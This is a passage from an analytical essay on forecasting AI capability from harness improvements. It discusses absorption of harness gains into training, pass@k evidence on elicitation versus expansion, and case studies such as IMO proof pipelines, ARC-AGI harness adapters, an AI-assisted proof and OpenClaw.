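Wang and Huang conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether harnesses matter more or less as models grow. The models they tested are tiny by current standards, but the same faults can affect any comparison, including Starace's best-minus-worst gaps.

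### When training takes over the harness's work

A harness's gain can also shrink through absorption, when developers train the next model to do the harness's work. Schiestle and Imbrie, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort AI innovations by where an idea starts and what it improves:

| | Improves a model | Improves a system |
|---|---|---|
| Idea starts in a model | Early recurrent networks led to the transformer | Language models led to prompt engineering and document retrieval |
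| Idea starts in a system | AlphaGo led to AlphaGo Zero; step-by-step prompting led to o1 | Simple document retrieval led to retrieval from a graph of linked facts |

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search through possible moves with two networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and learned entirely from games against itself. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero still searched ahead during play, so training replaced only part of the system. Learning without human games was also a major change, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the merger alone.

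The step from prompting to o1 is a closer parallel to today's harnesses. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason step by step without a prompt telling it to. Adding the prompt would probably have helped o1 little, although step-by-step reasoning mattered more than before. A shrinking gain can therefore mean that a harness technique worked and was then trained into the model. Hu and colleagues suspect something similar in software repair, where developers may have trained recent models specifically for such tasks.

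Models can absorb some of a harness's contributions more easily than others. Training can teach a model to plan or check its work, but it cannot supply files that change after training ends. There may also be theoretical limits, since a conditional theorem by Gai, Block and Risteski rules out absorbing some searches into a model that answers briefly.

### Models trained inside a harness

Developers can also train a model to work well in a particular harness. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3.5-4B on software tasks. They trained a separate version in each of four harnesses, using the same starting model and recipe, and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness where it had trained.

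| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The 0.6-point gain amounts to three tasks out of 500. Xu and colleagues attribute the 22.6-point gain to the model's unfamiliarity with Codex's tools and format for submitting work, whereas it already suited Qwen Code, which its own developer made. Training cut the gap between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14. Much of the original gap therefore came from the model's lack of practice with Codex, and anyone who compared the harnesses without this training would have wrongly attributed that part to Codex's design. Because training changed the weights, none of these gains is strictly a system-level gain.

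Training does not always narrow the score differences between harnesses. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts pooled from four harnesses. Two versions of the training raised the average score in those harnesses by an estimated 0.5 and 0.8 points, but neither produced a significant gain in a fifth, unseen harness. The best and worst of the four harnesses still differed by 7.1 points. The model solved only about 6% of tasks on average, so it had few successes to learn from. Xu and colleagues' model generated new attempts as it improved, which may also explain why it learned more.

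The gain from a harness also depends on when the model receives it. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses in a text simulation of household chores. The most informative harness gave detailed instructions for each tool and listed the tools available at every moment. Before any training, the more capable models gained more from it. But models that trained in a bare harness and received the informative one only afterwards did worse than models that had it throughout. Models trained in the bare harness got good results with the original tools, but did far worse when the researchers renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5, although the possible actions stayed the same.

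A company's own harness is still not always the best one for its model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score in Codex on any of three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two, but on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands. On the same tasks, moving from OpenHands to the lean harness PI cut Claude's score from 57% to 30% and raised GPT's from 49% to 60%. GPT usually set its own time limits on commands, and PI sets none by default. The same change of harness can therefore help one leading model and hurt another, so a gain measured on one may not carry over to a rival of similar strength.

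### What to check before carrying a gain forward

The most useful test is to run the old and new harnesses on several models from one family, including the newest. The forecaster should choose the harnesses and tasks in advance, and include tasks that the newest model usually fails. If the gain shrinks as models get stronger, in both percentage points and log-odds, and still shrinks after excluding tasks on which every combination of model and harness scores 0% or 100%, the shrinkage is probably real.

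The next step is to find out which part of the harness produces the gain. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Helper agents designed for the task added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while compressing old messages lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. A gain from planning advice may disappear once developers train the next model to plan. Access to current files is likely to help for longer, provided the next model still needs those files.

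A separate check is needed for whether a gain depends on the model's familiarity with the harness. If renaming the tools removes most of the gain, the model has probably learned one particular interface, and a successor with different training may not benefit. A new model that does poorly in an unfamiliar harness may also improve greatly with a little training.

Where no such tests exist, past results give a rough starting point for forecasts about software repair. When Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three fuller harnesses kept 40%, 42% and 72% of their lead over mini-SWE-agent. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that about half of a gain will carry over to the next model than that all of it will. For long, unfamiliar tasks that current models mostly fail, the evidence does not justify the same discount, but there is also too little of it to assume that gains will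 grow.

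## Telling new abilities from more reliable ones

A new harness can raise a model's score through expansion (solving tasks the model couldn't solve before) or elicitation (solving more often the tasks it already solves sometimes). *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy mixes the two. Forecasters need to separate them because gains from elicitation stop once the model always solves the tasks it used to solve only sometimes.

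### How the order can reverse

Suppose that with harness A a model solves half of all tasks every time and never solves the rest. With harness B it can solve 80% of tasks, but each attempt at one of them succeeds only half the time. With *k* independent attempts:

harness A: pass@k = 50%
harness B: pass@k = 80% × (1 − 0.5^k)

| Attempts | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
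| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 79.7% |

A developer who replaced B with A would report a ten-point improvement, even though the share of tasks the system could solve at least sometimes had fallen from 80% to 50%.

To draw such curves for real systems, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked from the *n* all failed. A task with 2 successes in 64 runs, for example, has a pass@8 of about 24%. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k, also known as its coverage.

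The test comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the untrained models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's most probable answer was right only after training. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

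### The same test applied to harnesses

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses in this way. They started with a simple harness for each kind of task and rewrote it using Meta-Harness, an automated optimizer in which Claude Opus 5 read the code, scores and logs of earlier versions and proposed up to 40 new ones. They used separate tasks to select a version, then ran the original and optimized harnesses 64 or 128 times on every test task. The weights of the model doing the tasks never changed. For comparison, they ran a stronger system in the original harness.

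| Benchmark | Task | Model | Stronger system | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | Diagnose an illness from described symptoms | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 212 |
| LawBench | Name the criminal charges in a case | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 100 |
| USPTO | Work out the starting materials of a chemical reaction | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 100 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using facts from several articles | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 |
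| AppWorld | Do jobs in simulated apps by writing code | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 168 |

In the first three benchmarks, the model receives a fixed input, and the harness mainly determines which solved examples accompany it. The results are:

| Benchmark and attempts | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimized harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
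| Symptom2Disease, 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease, 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench, 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench, 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO, 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO, 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the small model in its optimized harness leads a model six times its size by 16 points at one attempt. The larger model pulls ahead at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64. At one attempt, the small model scores 25 points higher in the optimized harness than in its original one, and 21 of those points come from 49 cases that it solved at least once in both. It solved seven cases only in the optimized harness and four only in the original. Eleven coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so there is only very weak evidence that the optimized harness expanded the set of cases the model can solve.

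The optimized harness also reduced coverage at 64 attempts by 6 to 11 points, compared with the original harness, when Kim and colleagues moved it to three new classification datasets. In one of them, Banking77, every customer message has exactly one correct label, but the optimized harness switched to a prompt permitting several labels whenever the list of labels was long. That rule suits criminal cases with several charges, but on Banking77 it produced two labels for messages about bank cards.

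The results were better on HotpotQA and AppWorld, where the model acts and receives new information. Across all HotpotQA questions, two optimized harnesses put the 8B model ahead of the 32B model at one attempt, and one of them kept it ahead at 128. On the 41 hard questions, though, the 8B model with an optimized harness solved 29 or 30 within 128 attempts (71% to 73%), compared with 29 before optimization (71%) and 32 for the 32B model (78%), a difference of at most three questions.

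Kim and colleagues then repeated the optimization with more hard questions. The model's single-attempt success rate on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%. Coverage stayed at 73%, so the optimizer had made success more frequent without increasing the total number of questions solved.

On the 63 hard AppWorld tasks, coverage rose from 52 tasks (82.5%) to between 56 and 58 (89% to 92%). This is the study's best sign of expansion on hard tasks, but the same model also reached 58 in the original harness by reasoning for longer (high reasoning).

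### What an environment adds

One HotpotQA question depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice, but its second search only restated the question. In 128 runs it never found the article on the producer, George Litto, and the model answered that the articles did not mention a producer. The optimized harness searched for the name that the first search had found. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. More attempts with the original harness would have been almost useless, because the missing fact never entered the model's input.

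Zhai and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale by varying both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed per attempt. They used an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B and questions that needed two steps, such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?"

| Searches allowed | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 34% | 76% |
| 5 | 36% | 77% |

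With one search, the model solved ten times as many questions in a single attempt as it did in 64 attempts without search. This expansion came from changing only a harness setting, and most of it came from having access to the articles. The model solved two thirds of the two-step questions with one search, which Zhai and colleagues argue is impossible, so many of those questions must have been easier than intended. More interaction could also lower scores. On questions that compare two things, allowing five searches instead of two lowered the single-attempt score from 32% to 19%.

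Harnesses for fixed inputs generally make a model's existing abilities more reliable, while harnesses for tasks with an environment can add new ones. But having an environment is not enough. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) automatically revised a harness for command-line tasks, where a model can inspect files and run programs. Averaged over three models, the revised harness reached 79% in five attempts, while five plain attempts in the original harness reached 82%. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules, revising the harness for each game scored 80% higher than spending the same budget on retries. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games suit the method because they leave room for improvement, require adaptation to new rules and give detailed feedback. Command-line agents in a well-built harness can already get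 most of the information they need.

### Where the test misleads

Even 128 failures in a row don't prove that a task is out of reach, since a system with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row about 28% of the time. Zhai and colleagues strictly define expansion as solving a problem that the earlier system could not solve in any number of attempts. But Yue and colleagues note that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so hardly any gain could meet this definition. In practice, expansion always means solving a problem that the earlier system could not solve within some limited number of attempts.

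Large budgets bring their own trouble, because lucky guesses count as successes. Symptom2Disease has 22 possible diagnoses. Someone guessing at random 64 times would name the right one with probability

1 − (21/22)⁶⁴ ≈ 94.9%

which is about the coverage that Kim and colleagues measured with both harnesses. Their comparison at 64 attempts therefore says almost nothing about ability on this benchmark. At eight attempts, guessing reaches 31% and both harnesses about 92%, which is more informative. LawBench and USPTO require open-ended answers, so guessing is much less of a problem there. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 attempts for this reason.

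Checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change whether training appears to have added a new ability. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. But in a different comparison, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used a model to check the reasoning and counted only answers with correct reasoning. By that count, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

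The end of a pass@k curve is also noisy. When *k* equals the number of runs, as in Kim and colleagues' results at 64 and 128 attempts, a single success decides whether a task counts as solved. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings become unstable there. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of tasks that a system solves at or above each level of reliability, which shows both coverage and consistency. In the example of harnesses A and B, B solves 80% of tasks at a required reliability of 50%, while A solves 50%. At a required reliability of 90%, B solves none and A still solves 50%.

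Coverage also depends on how varied the attempts are. The optimized LawBench harness normally rebuilt its memory of solved examples for each repetition. When Kim and colleagues reused one memory throughout, the single-attempt score barely changed, but coverage at 64 attempts fell from 56% to 53%, which was the original harness's coverage. The optimized harness's small apparent gain in coverage may therefore have come from changing the examples rather than using them better.

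Comparisons between harnesses need to control for repeated attempts. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 147 of 300 software problems with the best of five harnesses, and 184 with at least one of the five. The paper interprets the extra 37 as problems that a better harness could recover. But using five harnesses also gave the model five attempts at each problem, and running the best harness five times might have recovered many of the same problems. Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. They compared two harnesses over two runs, and on 12 tasks exactly one harness succeeded in each run. The same harness won both times on five of these tasks and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. This doesn't rule out *ReCreate*'s interpretation, because the newer models Liu and Han tested may depend less on the harness than GPT-4o did.

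Finally, Kim and colleagues used one optimizer and fairly small models, and a much stronger model wrote the harnesses. A harness can give the model running in it some of its builder's ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), harnesses written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from about 49% to 76%, with the largest gains where the builder could turn the reasoning into fixed rules. A leading model has no stronger model to write its harness, so expansion measured on small models may overstate how much a leading model would gain.

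### Does reliability count for less?

If a new harness only elicits abilities the model already has, the model's coverage in the old harness limits the gain. Epoch AI applied this reasoning to FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, and each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57%, and it estimated that running them all indefinitely would bring the total to less than 70%.

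That ceiling applied only to the models of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which is harder than the problems Epoch AI had analyzed. Faulty problems may also have caused part of the ceiling. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42%.

The limit on what can be solved sometimes depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had, although it was also a different model. The external search that Gai and colleagues analyzed also extends what a model can solve.

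Reliability also has more practical value than one might expect from a gain limited to tasks the model could already sometimes solve. On LawBench, the optimized harness solved 44% of tasks on the first attempt. The original solved only 42% at least once in eight attempts, and it would have needed a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers.

Long tasks give a stronger reason to take reliability seriously. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so 128 runs would all fail about 88% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that the model can't solve it. If a new harness raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. The pass@k test counts this as expansion, although the model could already do every step.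 On long tasks, then, better elicitation of individual steps can produce expansion in the tasks the model completes, and a ceiling measured on short questions doesn't apply. The ceiling still holds where a necessary step has practically no chance of success, such as finding the Litto article by repeating the original question.

### What each kind of gain means for a forecast

For short tasks, a forecaster can estimate how much further elicitation could raise scores. The 20B model solves 44% of LawBench cases in one attempt and 56% at least once in 64 attempts, so solving all of those cases on the first attempt would add about 12 points. A forecast that extended the earlier 25-point gain as a trend would be far too high. For long tasks, the forecaster should measure the new harness directly, because a modest improvement per step could have a large effect over many steps.

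The old harness's results set no such ceiling on expansion, but how far expansion extends depends on what the new harness supplies. Better follow-up searches should help with other questions where one fact leads to the next, but there is no reason to expect them to help with classifying criminal charges. Expansion can also affect later models. Kim and colleagues point out that even rare successes on previously unsolved tasks can be used for further search or training, whereas more frequent success on familiar tasks adds fewer new examples.

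A forecaster who has only single-attempt scores has to guess whether a gain comes from new abilities or more reliable ones. In Kim and colleagues' three repetitions of the optimization, the average gain over the original harness was smaller at the largest number of attempts tested than at one attempt, for text classification, HotpotQA and AppWorld. Unless the new harness gives the model information or actions it lacked, the safer assumption is that most of the gain is elicitation.

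## Checking the largest reported jumps

A few reported jumps are much larger than most measured gains from a new harness. In 2025, two researchers raised public models from below bronze-medal standard to gold on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2026, a change of harness raised one model's score on a set of games by as much as 80 points, and a startup's research system proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Headlines about such jumps rarely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Five questions help to do so:

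1. What did the same model score without the system? A forecaster who doesn't know this may credit the harness with what the model could already do.
2. How many calls or dollars did it take? A jump that costs forty times as much per task may matter only for valuable tasks.
3. Was there an automatic verifier? If the gain depends on one, it may not carry over to work that lacks one.
4. Would an older model have managed it in the same system? If not, nobody could have produced the jump earlier just by assembling the parts.
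5. Did the next model do it alone? If so, the harness brought the capability forward by the time between the two.

### Gold-medal proofs from public models

The IMO sets six problems, and each requires a complete proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a harness in which one model both writes and grades the proofs:

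1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a grader and lists every error and gap.
4. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
5. The harness accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

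The harness solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. The baselines come from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on newly released competitions. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose the most promising one, which people then graded. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, so the harness added roughly 45 to 62 percentage points. These baselines are fairly demanding because they already include many attempts and a way to choose among them.

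The amount of computation used is less clear. An accepted proof takes at least seven calls, for a draft, a revision and five checks. But Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so they may have used far more computation than 32 single attempts would. Their first solutions to two problems also relied on hints, to use induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

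Part of the gain probably came from longer reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each later step gave it a new allowance, while each baseline solution had to fit within a single allowance.

The model checked its own proofs, without a separate program to verify them. Checking five times helps only with faults that the model sometimes catches. If the checks are independent, a fault that it misses 20% of the time passes all five about 0.03% of the time, while one that it misses 90% of the time passes all five 59% of the time. Huang and Yang found that the model seldom missed critical errors when grading, but they did not measure how often it did.

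Better evidence comes from an independent test by the MathArena team, which ran the harness's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code's release. The system scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. The 37-point gain is smaller than the gain on the IMO, but it suggests that the harness is unlikely to have worked only on the problems its designers had studied.

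Huang and Yang's three models had baselines ranging from 21% to 38%, but all three solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Huang and Yang did not try an older model, and a weaker one might have gained much less. When Gai and colleagues put a tree of calls around a small model trained to write proofs, versions with five to seven calls brought no clear improvement.

The ability may already have been latent in the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that models available in March 2025 had much of what they needed to solve many problems of this kind, and treats the later olympiad results of Google's Deep Think as a sign of that potential being realised. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the first public version of Deep Think reached only a bronze-equivalent score on the 2025 problems, so for a while two researchers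 with prompts and a public model did better than a special reasoning mode from the model's own developer.

That lead did not last long. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks for their models on the new IMO problems. Either company's "model" may include a harness of its own. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a much cheaper result, but Cline, which makes a coding agent, took the best score on each problem from several attempts and counted only the cost of the best run, so the real cost was higher. These results suggest, but don't prove, that newer models needed little of what Huang and Yang had built.

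### Puzzles and games

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. For its standard scores, ARC Prize gives the model no harness and no tools, so the baseline is unusually clean. It lists outside systems on a separate community leaderboard and verifies few of them. To be verified, a system must be open source, and its scores on public and withheld puzzles must agree to within three points.

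One system that passed came from the company Poetiq. According to ARC Prize (2025), it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) instead compares Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own intensive reasoning mode, which scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. In that comparison, Poetiq's system scored higher and cost less per puzzle.

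ARC Prize calls such systems refinement loops. The harness produces many candidate solutions, tests them on the puzzle's examples and uses the results to revise them. A candidate that fails the examples is wrong, but one that passes may still have the wrong rule, so the examples are only a partial verifier. Poetiq's comparison does not show how much of the gain would have come from spending $31 on plain attempts and keeping those that fit the examples.

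Poetiq's system worked with more than one model. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% alone, but at a cost of about $60 per puzzle. It reported 75% with the newer GPT-5.2, though not on the official withheld puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. By July 2026, about eight months after Poetiq announced its result, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% by itself, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

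Two things complicate that comparison. ARC Prize suspected that developers' training data included many ARC puzzles, intentionally or not, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly although the prompt did not mention colours. It also expected developers to move general refinement techniques "behind the API", the interface through which outsiders call a model. A newer model that appears to work alone could therefore be using a refinement loop on the developer's servers.

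ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so it measures efficiency as well as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. OpenAI researchers read its attempts and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

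OpenAI's researchers then kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old messages instead of dropping them. The score rose to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, with a "provider adapter" that preserves reasoning and condenses long conversations.

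| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

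At the same effort level, the adapter added 36 to 80 points and cut the cost by 34% to 60%. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance may explain why the model scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. But chance is very unlikely to explain gains this large from the adapter at all six levels.

Whether this counts as a new system making a model more capable depends on the baseline. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and the standard harness removes that reasoning. The gain is therefore real and large for a forecaster whose figures come from the standard harness, but people who use the model in OpenAI's products already have much of it. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve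 the games using only its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The model mattered at least as much as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, changing the model raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, which accounts for 55 of the 92 points. The adapter adds the other 37. If Sol had received the adapter first and gained 25 points, as it did on the public games, the change of model would account for 67. With the same two memory features, the older model, Sol, scored 38.3%, far below Astra's score.

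Scores without the adapter also rose quickly. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score on 30 June 2026 was 1.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% less than four weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed that rise to better reasoning.

### A proof with no known division of credit

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how often a computer must read its input. After *T* reads, a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes"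 on most inputs by reading influential bits until the value is nearly settled. The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of *T*, rather than exponentially.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes an in-house research system that ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them.

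The verifier here was about as reliable as any available. The remaining risk with a formal proof is that the formal statement differs from the problem people care about. Swayne reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that PSI also formalised the original conjecture, and human experts have since read and understood the proof.

Nobody outside PSI can say how much the system contributed. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know what role the system played compared with the model. Lean's checks and three days of work presumably helped, but a simple loop with access to Lean could have provided both. Anthropic's unreleased model may have been strong enough to find the proof in such a loop, or PSI's way of organising the search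 may have been essential.

OpenAI had published AI solutions to many open problems a few weeks earlier. Aaronson was surprised that this conjecture was not among them, because he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If it had, at least one other strong combination of model and harness had failed. But OpenAI's model and harness both differed from PSI's, so even a confirmed failure would not show whether the model or the harness made the difference. Human work had also brought the problem closer to a solution. Four researchers at Stanford had settled a special case in August, and PSI's proof builds on ideas from several earlier mathematicians.

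Four runs with the same budget would separate the model's contribution from the system's. The unreleased model and an older public one would each run once in PSI's system and once in a simple loop with Lean. Even then, one theorem would give very little information about success rates. A forecaster would also need to know how many other open problems the system had tried and failed to solve.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several other mathematical systems for which it is just as hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. Aletheia, a research agent, runs Google's Deep Think in a loop of generating, verifying and revising, much like Huang and Yang's. Nomos combined a harness with further training of the model, and the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 trained models specifically to verify proofs, so neither result came from an unchanged model.

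Scientific American described a system that allows a cleaner comparison. In a test of ten problems, researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University used the same ChatGPT model as another entrant, but let it consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. Their system scored best, solving six or seven problems. Query charges in the test reached almost $1,000 in some cases. The council also brought in knowledge from other companies' models, so the result doesn't show how much one model gains from better software alone.

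### OpenClaw, AutoGPT and the threshold argument

OpenClaw is the most popular example of a system assembled from existing parts. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built it as free software that connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and lets people run agents from a home computer. Almost nobody in the industry had heard of it a few months earlier, but by March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was calling it "definitely the next ChatGPT". The computer scientist David Bader described what this meant for the industry as "The models become the engine; the agent framework becomes the car" (quoted in Vanian, 2026, *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*).

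Most of the evidence for a jump in capability is adoption, which also depends on price, convenience and publicity. Users' experiences were mixed. The developer Gavriel Cohen found that OpenClaw could not reliably tell one WhatsApp group's messages from another's, and wrote his own version. A Wall Street analyst who tried OpenClaw called it "janky" and very insecure, but could see how it might become powerful. The investor Jerry Chen, whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, said the excitement came from OpenClaw making AI tangible to more people, and that the underlying models were as important as ever.

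Sceptics of assembly can go further than Chen. Loops, tools and memory files had been available for years, so they can argue that these parts do not explain why such an assistant took off in early 2026. On their view, it worked because models had just become reliable enough for almost any reasonable assembly to work.

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in spring 2023, is the main evidence for the threshold argument. It used the same basic idea, giving GPT-4 a goal, web access, files and a memory, and calling the model repeatedly so that it could plan and carry out its own steps. It attracted enormous attention, but users found that it often got stuck repeating steps, drifted away from the goal or ran up charges without finishing.

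Gradual improvement in a model can produce a threshold like this, because errors compound over a long task. On a job with 30 steps that must all be right, a model that improves from 95% to 98% per step goes from succeeding about 21% of the time to about 55%. Someone who won't use an assistant that fails four times out of five may start using it at 55%, even if the software around it hasn't changed. ARC Prize saw something similar in its games. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

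The threshold argument is plausible, but comparing two products is weak evidence for it, because OpenClaw differs from AutoGPT in its design as well as its models. A direct test would run AutoGPT's original code with a 2026 model, and OpenClaw with the GPT-4 of 2023, on the same errands. If the 2026 model succeeds in both programs and GPT-4 succeeds in neither, the threshold argument is right. If only the 2026 model running in OpenClaw succeeds, both the newer model and the newer program were necessary, and a forecaster who tracked only models would have expected useful assistants too early.

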